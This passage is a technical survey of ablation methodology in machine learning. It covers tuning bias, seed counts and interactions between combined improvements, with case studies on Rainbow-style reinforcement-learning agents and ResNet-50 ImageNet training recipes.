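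A leave-one-out test also can't show how much a change contributed historically. Suppose A was discovered first and raised the score from 60 to 64, and years later someone added B, which does the same job. Removing A from today's recipe doesn't lower the score, but for years A was responsible for the whole improvement. The test can also overstate a change's historical contribution, because several later changes may depend on one that added nothing when it was new, and removing it would lose their gains. A ladder that adds changes in order of discovery is closer to the history, provided each step uses settings that suited the recipe of its time.

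### Unequal tuning

An ablation can be biased if settings such as the learning rate aren't retuned, because their best values often depend on the rest of the recipe. Suppose a full recipe scores 70. Without one of its parts, it scores 63 at the same learning rate and 66 after retuning. A leave-one-out test without retuning would put the part's contribution at 7 points, although dropping the part and retuning loses only 4. Apart from noise, skipping the retuning can only overstate the contribution, because the reduced recipe can't score higher at the full recipe's settings than at its own best ones.

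An add-one test that keeps the baseline's settings can understate a change's gain, because those settings may not suit the change. Without retuning, the sum of add-one gains is therefore too low and the sum of leave-one-out gains is too high. Both errors make changes look more complementary than they are.

The bias reverses if researchers tune each new change but leave the baseline at its default settings. The add-one gains are then too large, so the combination seems to fall short of their sum even if the changes are independent. *FairPrep* (2019) found this imbalance in an influential comparison of methods for making classifiers fairer, which had tuned the fairness methods but not the underlying classifiers.

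Automated research systems can make unequal tuning routine. *NanoResearch* (2026), an AI system that plans and runs experiments, has a stored rule to remove exactly one component in each ablation and keep the optimizer and training schedule fixed. The rule prevents accidental differences between runs, but it will exaggerate the value of any component that the chosen settings depend on. Gundlach and colleagues instead tried at least three learning rates for every ablated model.

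Retuning can introduce its own errors, as Fostiropoulos and Itti show in *ABLATOR* (2023), which presents software for large ablation experiments. They compared five optimizers on tabular data about forests. Random sampling gave each optimizer about a fifth of the trials, but an automated search for good settings spent 76% of its trials on one optimizer. The search tried few settings for the other four, so their estimated performance fell. Larger models also ran out of memory more often, so an analysis that ignores failed runs will favor small models.

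Even with fair sampling, the result depends on whether researchers compare best or average trials. Across the regression datasets in *ABLATOR*, the optimizer RAdam had an average rank of 2.25 when judged by its best trial and 3.75 when judged by the mean of its trials. Fostiropoulos and Itti suggest that complex methods may need a large tuning budget to give good results, so equal budgets can still favor simpler ones.

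### Too few seeds

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, lists ablations with a single seed as a common failure and gives a rule for choosing the number of seeds:

seeds ≈ 8 · (s/Δ)²

Here Δ is the smallest gain worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. This many seeds gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of Δ at the usual 5% significance level. With the seed noise that Picard measured on CIFAR-10, detecting a gain of 0.2 points takes roughly 20 seeds per recipe, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes roughly 40.

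Sums of leave-one-out gains are especially sensitive to noise in the full recipe's score. If a researcher tests ten changes with one run each and the full recipe scores half a point too high, each gain will be half a point too large. The sum will then be 5 points too high, but the total gain only half a point too high, so one lucky run will make the changes appear strongly complementary. Running extra seeds of the full recipe is therefore the way to improve such a test with the least compute. In an add-one test, the same is true of the baseline.

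### Bundles

Researchers often add or remove several changes together. If a new layer gains 5 points and the initialization that comes with it loses 2, an ablation of the pair shows a gain of 3. The researchers then keep both, although the layer alone would have been better.

The gate in Sengupta's study may be a real example. To keep the number of parameters in use roughly constant, Sengupta narrowed other layers when adding the gate, from 1,408 units to 1,240 in the standard version. The gate's average effect was near zero, which could mean that it does nothing or that it helps about as much as the narrower layers hurt. Training the model with and without the gate at both widths would show which explanation is right.

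## Rainbow and later combinations in game-playing agents

Some of the most detailed studies of combined improvements come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, such as points in a video game. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to one such agent and then removed each in turn.

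### Deep Q-learning and six of its weaknesses

All six improvements build on the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. For each action a in a situation s, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ of 0.99 per step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random in order to explore. It keeps its last million steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. If a step brought reward r and led to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) toward

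target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. An older copy of the network, called the target network, computes these estimates, so the target doesn't change with every update.

Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to make the target too high. If four actions are all worth 10 and the network estimates their values as 8, 9, 11 and 12, the target uses 12. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using the current network to select the action and the target network to estimate its value.

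The one-step target also spreads news of a reward slowly, because each update carries it back by only one step. Multi-step returns add up several real rewards before relying on an estimate. Rainbow uses three:

target = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³ · max Q(s‴, a′)

DQN draws steps uniformly from its memory, so it spends many updates on steps it already predicts well. Prioritized replay draws a step more often if the network's last error on it was large.

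Dueling networks help where the choice of action hardly matters. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game in which steering matters only when a collision is near. Their network estimates the value V of the situation and the advantage A of each action separately, then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A over all actions

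In a small maze with five actions, this network learned about as fast as an ordinary one. It learned faster when the maze had 10 or 20 actions, most of which did nothing.

DQN learns only the average total reward. Distributional learning instead estimates a probability for each of 51 possible totals between −10 and 10, which gives the network more to learn from each step. Noisy networks offer another way to explore, since occasional random actions rarely produce the long sequence of moves that a game such as Montezuma's Revenge requires before the first reward. A noisy network adds random noise to its parameters and learns how much to keep in each situation.

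### Rainbow on 57 Atari games

Combining the parts in Rainbow required some changes. Prioritized replay, for example, had to rank steps by the error in the whole distribution instead of in Q. Hessel and colleagues tuned the most sensitive settings by hand and used the same settings for all 57 games. They scaled each game's scores so that random play is 0% and a human expert's average is 100%, then took the median over the games. The usual test starts each game with up to 30 idle steps, while the "human starts" test begins at points taken from experts' games.

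| Agent | Median, usual test | Median, human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Double DQN with prioritized replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with dueling | 151% | 117% |
| DQN with noisy networks | 118% | 102% |
| DQN with distributional learning | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

The prioritized replay and dueling agents also used double Q-learning, so each agent's gain over DQN comes from two changes. No agent in the table adds only multi-step returns to DQN.

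These gaps rule out a proper add-one test, but a rough comparison is possible. In the usual test, double Q-learning adds 38 points to DQN, noisy networks add 39 and distributional learning adds 85. Prioritized replay and dueling add 23 and 34 points to double DQN. These five gains sum to 219 points, but Rainbow gains only 144 over DQN, even though it also uses multi-step returns. Multiplying the ratios would give a score 7.1 times DQN's, while Rainbow's actual score is 2.8 times DQN's. With human starts, the five gains sum to 158 points and Rainbow gains 85.

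By this measure the improvements overlap, since Rainbow clearly beats every other agent in the table, but by less than the separate gains suggest. Hessel and colleagues call the parts largely complementary, meaning that they work well together, not that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. The comparison is also imprecise, because some scores come from earlier papers and others from new runs, and the median score can come from different games for different agents. Rainbow also uses the Adam optimizer instead of the original DQN's RMSProp, so part of its gain may come from this seventh change.

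Rainbow's advantage looks larger when measured by training time. It reached DQN's best median score after 7 million frames and passed the best final score of every other agent in the comparison after 44 million. A full run takes 200 million frames, so Rainbow was up to 29x faster than DQN and up to 4.5x faster than the strongest of the others. Frame counts are a fair measure of training time because the variants' running times differed by less than 20%.

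Wang and colleagues had already combined two of these changes, prioritized replay and dueling. With human starts, their double DQN had a median of 110.9%. Adding prioritized replay raised it to 112.9%, adding dueling raised it to 117.1%, and adding both raised it to 115.3%. On this measure the pair did slightly worse than dueling alone, which would be interference if the gap is more than noise. They still reported the pair as the new record for Atari overall.

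### What happened when parts were removed

Removing prioritized replay or multi-step returns hurt Rainbow most. The full agent beat both reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Noisy networks also raised the median score. Removing them caused large losses in several games but small gains in others.

The value of distributional learning in Rainbow depended on the length of training. For the first 40 million frames, the agent performed equally well without it. After that, the version without it fell behind, mainly on games where play was near or above human level. A test that ended at 40 million frames would therefore have shown no benefit from including it.

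Removing double Q-learning or dueling barely changed the median. Dueling's effect seemed to vary between games, though, helping where the agent was already well above human level and hurting where the agent was weak. Hessel and colleagues conclude that all but one of the parts brought clear benefits, but the median results don't support that for double Q-learning or dueling.

A part can be useful even if removing it from Rainbow lowers the score only slightly, as double Q-learning shows. It adds 38 points to plain DQN, about as much as noisy networks, so something else in Rainbow must be providing much of the same benefit. Hessel and colleagues suspect distributional learning. This method caps estimates at 10, but the true totals were often higher, so the agent without double Q-learning underestimated its rewards. The cap happened to prevent the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant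 to correct. Double Q-learning might matter again if someone widened the range.

Removing multi-step returns may likewise have hurt Rainbow so much because they interact with its other parts. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) tested which parts let an agent benefit from a larger replay memory, using a simpler Rainbow that adds prioritized replay, multi-step returns, distributional learning and Adam to DQN. When each part was added to DQN alone, only the agent with multi-step returns improved materially with a larger memory. The researchers also removed each part from the simpler Rainbow in turn, and only the agent without multi-step returns failed to improve. Both experiments suggest that multi-step returns and a larger memory complement each other, so a team that tested a larger memory only on plain DQN would have wrongly dismissed it.

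### The same tests on smaller tasks

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimate that the evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), excluding tuning. That covers one version of the agent, run five times on each of 57 games, with each run taking five days. Testing all 64 combinations of the six improvements in the same way would take about 2.2 million GPU hours, or 250 years on one GPU.

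They therefore repeated the add-one and leave-one-out tests on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on five miniature Atari games. They tried several learning rates for each version. They averaged over 10 runs per game and 100 per control task, because 10 had been too few to separate the agents on the control tasks.

The full combination was again the best choice overall, but distributional learning was less reliable than in the original study. Adding it to DQN sometimes hurt performance, as in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and in the miniature game Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped, as in Seaquest, but agents without it did poorly at landing a simulated spacecraft. Whether a component helps or hurts can therefore depend on the task as well as on the other components used with it.

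Obando-Ceron and Castro also found that the DQN baseline had been weaker than it needed to be. DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. With the Adam optimizer, squared error worked much better on every small task and sometimes lifted DQN above the full Rainbow agent. They then compared both losses with both optimizers on 60 full-size Atari games. Squared error with Adam was far better than the original pairing of Huber loss with RMSProp, but with RMSProp the Huber loss tended to do better. The better loss therefore depends on the optimizer, and someone who tested only the loss on the original DQN would have kept Huber and missed the better combination.

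Some improvements didn't work together at all. Munchausen learning, a later method that adds to each reward a term based on how likely the agent was to choose its action, improved DQN on the miniature games, but Obando-Ceron and Castro couldn't get it to work with Rainbow's form of distributional learning or with double Q-learning.

### Beyond the Rainbow

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, repeated the exercise with six newer components:

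- the Impala network, a deeper image-processing network with shortcuts between layers
- a pooling layer that shrinks the network's output to a fixed size
- spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input
- implicit quantile networks, a form of distributional learning without a fixed range
- Munchausen learning
- 64 copies of the game running in parallel, with one large update per step

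Beyond the Rainbow kept Rainbow's prioritized replay, multi-step returns, dueling networks and noisy networks, but replaced its distributional method with implicit quantile networks. Double Q-learning became unnecessary because Munchausen learning averages over the next actions instead of taking the maximum.

The new agent scored 7.4 on 60 Atari games, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow. These scores are averages over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human level. The new agent trained in under 12 hours on a desktop computer, while Rainbow took 35.

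For the ablations, Clark and colleagues used Atari-5, a set of five games whose scores predict results on the full collection. The full agent scored 7.7. Rainbow with only the Impala network added scored 6.3, so the remaining changes together added 1.4 points. The Impala network had by far the largest effect, raising the score by 142%, which implies that the full agent scored about 3.2 without it.

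These figures nearly complete a two-by-two comparison of the Impala network with everything else that changed. The baseline is unclear, though, because Clark and colleagues list two versions of Rainbow, a simplified one that scores 1.3 on the same games and the full one, which scores 3.6.

| | Older network | Impala network |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 1.3 or 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Rainbow with the other changes | about 3.2 | 7.7 |

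With the simplified Rainbow as the baseline, the interaction is −0.5, a mild overlap. With the full version it is +1.8, which would mean that the other changes help only with the larger network. The headline gain also depends on the baseline, and is about sixfold over the simplified Rainbow and about twofold over the full one.

Two of the new components, the parallel games and the pooling layer, lowered the score, so a leave-one-out test on score alone would be a reason to drop them. Both stayed because the goal was a strong agent that runs on a desktop computer. Without the parallel games, training takes more than four times as long, and the pooling layer cuts the number of parameters by 77%.

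Munchausen learning can offset a side effect of implicit quantile networks, which make the agent change its preferred action more often. Clark and colleagues measured how often a single update changed that action in the shooting game Phoenix. It changed in 3.8% of situations with the full agent, 11.0% without Munchausen learning and 0.5% without implicit quantile networks. Removing either component cut the Phoenix score from 330,000 to under 190,000.

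### Combinations that disappointed

Researchers have also used the name Rainbow for agents with quite different parts. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) trained agents to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by changing how its lines connect. They used PPO, a different learning algorithm from the original Rainbow's, tested design choices one at a time and combined the best into a "Rainbow agent". This agent completed 94.0% of the simulated periods, compared with 78.6% for the baseline.

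| Change | Completed with only this change | Completed by the combination without it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the agent only the load on each line | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Act only when a line reaches 99% of its limit, not 95% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Return the grid to its standard layout when possible | 88.8% | 91.2% |
| Start with easier training conditions | 81.6% | 97.2% |
| Disconnect overloaded lines by rule | 81.4% | 95.4% |
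| Add a bonus and a penalty to the reward | 81.0% | 92.6% |

Four of the six reduced versions beat the full combination. The separate gains sum to 46.6 points, but the baseline had only 21.4 points left to gain, so some shortfall was inevitable. This ceiling doesn't explain the whole shortfall. If the changes were independent on the log-odds scale, which allows for a ceiling, the combination would have reached about 99.4% rather than 94.0%. A ceiling also can't explain why removing parts raised the score. Showing the agent only the line loads was the best single change, yet restoring the fuller view improved the combination from 94.0% to 97.8%.

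Some of this could be luck, since picking the best result for each design choice favors settings that happened to score well. The strongest changes may also have had similar effects. The baseline agent used 27.8 different actions on average. Showing only line loads cut this to 12.2, waiting for 99% load cut it to 14.2, and doing both cut it to 7.0. If the baseline's main fault was needless intervention, each change could fix most of it alone, and using both might have left the agent with too few responses. Van der Sar and colleagues do not determine the cause.

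The combination did better in a harder version of the task, where an opponent disconnects lines. It used a partly different set of changes there and survived 8.65% of the time steps, against 6.02% for the baseline. All five reduced versions did worse than the full one, but the full version still did worse than a simple greedy rule with no learning.

Rainbow's original six parts can also perform worse together than one of them does alone. *Unraveling the Rainbow* (Corrêa, Jesus and colleagues, 2025) applied them to job-shop scheduling, in which the agent assigns operations to machines so that all jobs finish as early as possible. The average completion time was 1,333 with DQN, 1,321 with distributional learning alone and 1,336 with Rainbow. In a more flexible version of the problem, the average was 217.7 with DQN, 216.7 with multi-step returns alone and 219.0 with Rainbow.

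Rainbow was therefore slightly worse than DQN in both cases, and worse than the best single change. There was little to combine, since the six separate gains and losses in the flexible version sum to an improvement of only 0.15. Corrêa and colleagues could tune the many settings only by hand, and the range of the distributional estimates was so sensitive that they had to adjust it for each problem type and size. Better tuning might therefore make the combination work.

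### Do combinations work because the parts fix different faults?

Hessel and colleagues chose their six improvements to address distinct problems, and included only one of the many exploration methods. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents Rainbow's components as fixes for different failures of DQN. This difference in purpose is a plausible reason for the agent's success. Prioritized replay changes which steps the agent learns from and multi-step returns change what it learns from each step, so neither makes the other redundant, and both remained valuable in the full agent.

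Clark and colleagues tried combining noisy networks with ordinary random actions, two methods that address the same problem by making the agent explore. In the basketball game Double Dunk, the agent scored 0 with noisy networks alone and 23 in the final version, which used both. But in Battle Zone and Phoenix, which reward precise control, the extra random actions reduced the score. The researchers therefore used both methods for the first half of training and then switched the random actions off.

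However, the gains from fixing different faults don't necessarily add. Double Q-learning and distributional learning were meant to solve separate problems, but they overlapped because of a cap on the estimates that was unrelated to either purpose. Multi-step returns and a larger memory also do different jobs, but together they achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Knowing what each part is for helps a builder avoid obvious duplicates but doesn't reveal these side effects. Fixing a fault also helps little on a task where that fault isn't holding the agent back, as in scheduling.

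Selection also makes successful combinations look more typical than they are. While developing their agent, Clark and colleagues dropped several ideas that didn't help. Changing the activation function drastically reduced performance, as did applying spectral normalization to more layers. They screened most ideas with a single run on each of three games. Their result is good evidence that a skilled team can assemble improvements that work together, but weaker evidence that improvements picked at random from the literature would also work together.

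A more direct test would group improvements before any training by the fault they address, then check whether pairs that address the same fault overlap more than other pairs. The small tasks in *Revisiting Rainbow* make this practical. The slowest control task takes under two hours per run on an ordinary processor, so running all 64 combinations of Rainbow's parts 100 times each on that task would take under 12,800 processor hours.

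## Combined recipes for image classification

Researchers have retrained the image classifier ResNet-50 many times with newer methods since its release in 2015, so its history shows how improvements accumulate on one network. They usually test it on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for validation. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the network's first guess matches the label. The original recipe scored 75.3%, and by 2021 two teams had passed 80% without changing the network.

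### Bag of Tricks

*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combined about a dozen small refinements, most of them already published. Together they raised accuracy from 75.87%, the paper's own baseline, to 79.29%, a gain of 3.42 points.

| Step | What it does | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 75.87% | |
| Faster training | Processes 1,024 images per step instead of 256, in a shorter number format, with three supporting changes | 76.21% | +0.34 |
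| ResNet-B | Rearranges the layers that shrink the image so that one of them stops ignoring three quarters of its input | 76.66% | +0.45 |
| ResNet-C | Replaces a large filter at the start of the network with three small ones | 76.87% | +0.21 |
| ResNet-D | Averages neighboring values so that the shortcuts around those shrinking layers also use all their input | 77.16% | +0.29 |
| Cosine decay | Lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve instead of in sudden drops | 77.91% | +0.75 |
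| Label smoothing | Trains the network to be about 90% confident in the right label, not 100% | 78.31% | +0.40 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels, with training extended from 120 to 200 epochs | 79.15% | +0.84 |
| Distillation | Also trains the network to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher | 79.29% | +0.14 |

In the faster-training step, batch size and warmup interact strongly. Bigger batches alone lowered accuracy from 75.87% to 75.17%. Adding warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, brought it back to 75.93%. Warmup added 0.76 points with big batches but only 0.16 with small ones, so most of its benefit came from recovering the accuracy lost to big batches. The faster setup was still worthwhile because it cut the time per epoch from 13.3 minutes to 4.4.

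He and colleagues also tested distillation without mixup. From a baseline of 78.31%, distillation alone added 0.36 points and mixup with its longer training added 0.84, but together they added 0.98 rather than 1.20. The gains seem to overlap slightly, though the 0.22-point shortfall may be noise. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou later trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds in *ResNet strikes back* (2021) and found a standard deviation of 0.10 points. With that much noise, an interaction measured from single runs has a typical error of 0.2 points, about the size of the shortfall.

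Most of the training refinements also helped two other networks, Inception-V3 and MobileNet, but distillation hurt both.

| Step | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | +0.75 | +0.69 | +0.93 |
| Label smoothing | +0.40 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Mixup and longer training | +0.84 | +0.37 | +0.35 |
| Distillation | +0.14 | −0.43 | −0.77 |

He and colleagues suggest that distillation failed because the teacher was a ResNet and these two students were not. A later result in *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2020) casts doubt on this, because distillation improved a ResNet-50 by 0.29 points even though its teacher, an EfficientNet, came from another family. The failure may instead be due to the settings, or to the label smoothing that He and colleagues used to train the teacher.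 The next section covers the conflict between label smoothing and distillation.

The recipe's value also depended on the task. When He and colleagues reused the trained networks to find objects in photographs, the four training refinements raised the score from 78.30 to 81.33. For semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, cosine decay raised the score from 38.88 to 39.33, but the full recipe lowered it to 38.40. He and colleagues suspect that training on softened labels blurs the detail that segmentation needs.

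### Training, architecture and longer runs

Lee and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 82.78%, but their additions to the architecture slowed the network from 536 images per second to 312. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, built a ladder of successive changes to ResNet-200, a deeper version of the same design. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a recipe that raised the accuracy of the unmodified ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 80.86%. The gains in the four ladders break down as follows.

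| Ladder | Total gain | Architecture | Longer training | Other training changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 3.42 | 0.95 | Included with mixup | 2.47 |
| Lee and colleagues | 5.91 | 2.70 | 0.41 | 2.80 |
| Bello and colleagues (ResNet-200) | 4.4 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 3.7 |
| PyTorch | 4.73 | None | 1.80 | 2.93 |

Some of these entries reflect more than one change. Lee and colleagues also trained for longer when they added mixup, and again when they added DropBlock, which blanks out random patches inside the network. One of their architecture steps also used larger images. Even so, training changes improved accuracy at least as much as architecture changes in every ladder. Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4% with the original architecture, so most of the improvement since 2015 didn't require a new one.

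In a ladder, the gain credited to a change depends on when it is added, as the results for longer training show. Bello and colleagues extended training from 90 to 350 epochs before adding most of their regularizers, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points because the network overfitted the training images. The PyTorch team extended training from 90 to 600 epochs after improving the learning rate and adding random image distortions, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The team warns that this figure is misleading, since the same extension would have helped the old baseline much less. Long training and regularization complement each other because extra passes give the network more time to learn but also to memorize, and regularization makes memorizing harder.

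Lee and colleagues also tested pairs of architecture changes. Selective kernels, which adjust how much the network uses each of several filters, added 1.62 percentage points of accuracy to a plain ResNet-50 and 1.46 to one with ResNet-D, so the gains from those two changes nearly add up. Squeeze-and-excitation, which strengthens some of the network's internal features and weakens others, reached 77.40% on its own, but adding it to selective kernels lowered accuracy from 77.92% to 77.50%. The two methods reweight features in similar ways.

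Lee and colleagues also report that architecture changes and regularization reinforce each other. On MobileNet, squeeze-and-excitation added 1.69 points without the regularizers and distillation and 2.05 points with them, a difference of 0.36. But in the comparison without them, training length also differed, with 120 epochs for the plain network and 360 for the one with squeeze-and-excitation. The true difference is larger than 0.36 points if longer training would have improved the plain network, and smaller, possibly zero, if the plain network would have overfitted.

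### Why weight decay needs retuning

Weight decay is itself a regularizer, so a setting that suits a plain recipe can be too strong for one with several other regularizers. Bello and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with two weight decay strengths. They evaluated each configuration on images held out from the training set and averaged the results of two runs.

| Other regularizers | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.00004 |
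|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| RandAugment and label smoothing | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| RandAugment, label smoothing and dropout | 82.2% | 82.7% |

RandAugment applies random distortions to the training images, and dropout sets some of the values entering the final layer to zero. Lowering the weight decay reduced the plain recipe's accuracy by one point but raised the most regularized recipe's accuracy by half a point. Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.2 points at the usual weight decay and raised it by 0.4 at the lower setting. A researcher who added dropout without lowering the weight decay would have rejected it and stopped at 82.4% accuracy instead of 82.7%.

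Differences this small are close to the noise, but ResNet-200 shows the same pattern. Lowering weight decay reduced its accuracy by 0.8 points without other regularizers and raised it by 0.2 points with four of them. Retuning weight decay after adding several regularizers also improved accuracy in PyTorch's recipe, by 0.53 points. The final weight decay was a fifth of its original strength and was not applied to some parameters.

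The size of the benefit from retuning is less clear. When changes were made to ResNet-200 one after another, adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and then reducing weight decay raised it by 1.5, the largest gain of any step. In the separate test on the same network, that reduction raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The two comparisons used different images for testing, which may explain part of the difference. The step-by-step comparison also attributes the whole 1.5 points to weight decay, though some of the gain came from regularizers whose benefit the old setting had limited.

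### The best combination depends on the training budget

Wightman and colleagues designed separate recipes for 100, 300 and 600 epochs of training, which reached 78.1%, 79.8% and 80.4% accuracy. They then measured how much two regularizers contributed to each recipe.

| Regularizer | 100 epochs | 300 epochs | 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic depth | −0.49 | +0.06 | +0.44 |
| Label smoothing | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.16 |

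Stochastic depth, which skips random layers, clearly hurt the shortest recipe and helped the longest. The effect of label smoothing is harder to separate from noise. Wightman and colleagues explain that methods such as stochastic depth slow learning early in training but improve the final result. A short run therefore learns more slowly and ends before the improvement appears.

Mosaic, which develops software for efficient training, published three recipes based on the same idea. All three change the architecture slightly to smooth the image before shrinking it.

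| Recipe | Epochs | Accuracy | Main regularizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Under 60 | 75–78.1% | Label smoothing |
| Medium | 60–240 | 78.1–79.5% | Adds mixup and sharpness-aware minimization |
| Hot | 240 or more | 79.5–81.0% | Adds RandAugment, stochastic depth and ColOut, which removes random rows and columns of pixels |

The Hot recipe also strengthens some regularizers. It blends images more heavily in mixup and applies sharpness-aware minimization every five steps instead of every ten. At 180 epochs, applying it more often did not change accuracy and added 17 minutes to training. At 450 epochs, it raised accuracy by only 0.09 points and added 41 minutes.

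In 30-epoch runs of an early Mild recipe, mixup and label smoothing together gave 75.91%, slightly less than either gave alone. Mosaic therefore kept only label smoothing for short runs, although its longer recipes use both. None of more than 500 development runs without RandAugment passed 79.87%, however long they lasted. A team that tested RandAugment only in short runs could easily have missed its value.

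Some regularizers also slow down every training step. RandAugment distorts images on the CPU, and adding it to Mosaic's baseline reduced the number of images processed per second by 18%. Avoiding such slowdowns helped the Mild recipe reach 76.6% accuracy in 25.3 minutes, 7.1 times faster than the 180 minutes a tuned baseline took. However, the Mild recipe is a poor choice for reaching 80%.

The best combination also depends on the network. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a network of similar size with a different architecture.

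| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network is the most accurate when all are trained with its own recipe, so a comparison using only one recipe would favor the network that recipe was tuned for. Larger networks also need more regularization. Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 81.8% to 82.4% by strengthening the regularizers in their 300-epoch recipe.

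### Did the gains shrink?

Ideally, a test for saturation would add the same change to a weak recipe and a strong one. The results for ResNet-D come close to such a test. Together with the two tweaks it builds on, ResNet-D added 0.95 points to the early recipe of He and colleagues, but only about 0.3 to the 600-epoch recipe of Wightman and colleagues. These gains removed 4.0% and 1.5% of the remaining errors, respectively. Squeeze-and-excitation added 1.1 points to Lee and colleagues' plain ResNet-50, but in the 600-epoch recipe it scored 0.4 points below the unmodified network. Wightman and colleagues didn't retune their recipe for either change, so their results may understate what the changes can add. Still, the results suggest that better training already provides some of the benefit these architecture changes used to bring.

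Later steps in Lee and colleagues' ladder added less than earlier ones. The first five after the baseline raised accuracy by 3.53 percentage points and the last five by 1.38, or 39% as much. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it is fairer to compare the share of remaining errors that each group removed. The early steps removed 15.3% and the late ones 7.4%, about half as much, so the gains shrank less on this measure.

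PyTorch's ladder shows no such decline. Excluding the switch to longer training, the first five changes added an average of 0.26 points each and the last five added 0.27. Without the retuning of weight decay, the later average falls to 0.21. PyTorch also calls the ladder an idealized version of a search with much backtracking, and it dropped techniques that gave no significant improvement, so the ladder can't show how often a new idea fails to help a strong recipe.

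How much a technique adds also depends on what is measured. The last technique Lee and colleagues added was AutoAugment, which distorts training images according to learned rules. It raised accuracy by only 0.09 points, but reduced a standardized measure of errors on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, from 54.1 to 48.9. Few of the other techniques improved robustness as much.

### The ceiling and label noise

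ImageNet's labels are unreliable enough to affect these comparisons. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. A third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8% show nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews an earlier estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong.

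A network can score above 88% even if 12% of the labels are wrong, because it can learn patterns in the dataset, including consistent labeling mistakes. Bello and colleagues cite a record of 90.2% by a network trained on additional images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that models get part of their accuracy from features specific to ImageNet that people don't notice. This may also help explain why the new labels raised the scores of ordinary classifiers by at most 1.2 points in Volkov and colleagues' tests.

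A 90% ceiling on accuracy would not fully explain why the gains shrank as Lee and colleagues added techniques. If errors on 10% of the images were impossible to remove, the first five steps removed 27% of the removable errors and the last five removed 16%. The size of the network probably also limited the gains, since the deeper ResNet-152 reached 84.19% with the same recipe.

Label noise can also make gains look larger than they are. Wightman and colleagues' 600-epoch recipe beat their 100-epoch one by 2.3 points on the original ImageNet labels but by only 1.2 on ReaL, a corrected set that accepts several answers for some images. Some of the extra gain may have come from predicting which of several valid labels ImageNet used. The longer recipe also gained 2.6 points on ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected in a similar way, so its advantage wasn't limited to the original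 test images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which introduced ReaL, found that progress on the original labels had become a weaker guide to progress on the corrected ones.

### Recipes since 2021

Researchers still use these ResNet-50 recipes, mainly as baselines. *Advancing Image Classification with Discrete Diffusion Classification Modeling* (2025) takes its stronger set of image distortions from Wightman and colleagues and describes it as state of the art for ResNets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) compares regularizers on ResNet-50 using the old 90-epoch recipe, then uses a newer PyTorch recipe as a further check. This check is useful because a regularizer that helps the old recipe may overlap with those already in the new one.

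More recent work combines improvements to newer networks. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) updated the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Their medium-sized model reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for DeiT-III, the previous best plain vision transformer. The two models differ by five architecture changes, and Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when they undid each one separately. The five losses sum to 0.66 points, while the total gain is about 0.36. If the scores were exact, this would mean that the changes strengthen one another, but chance could produce the same gap by raising the full model's score by less than 0.1 points.

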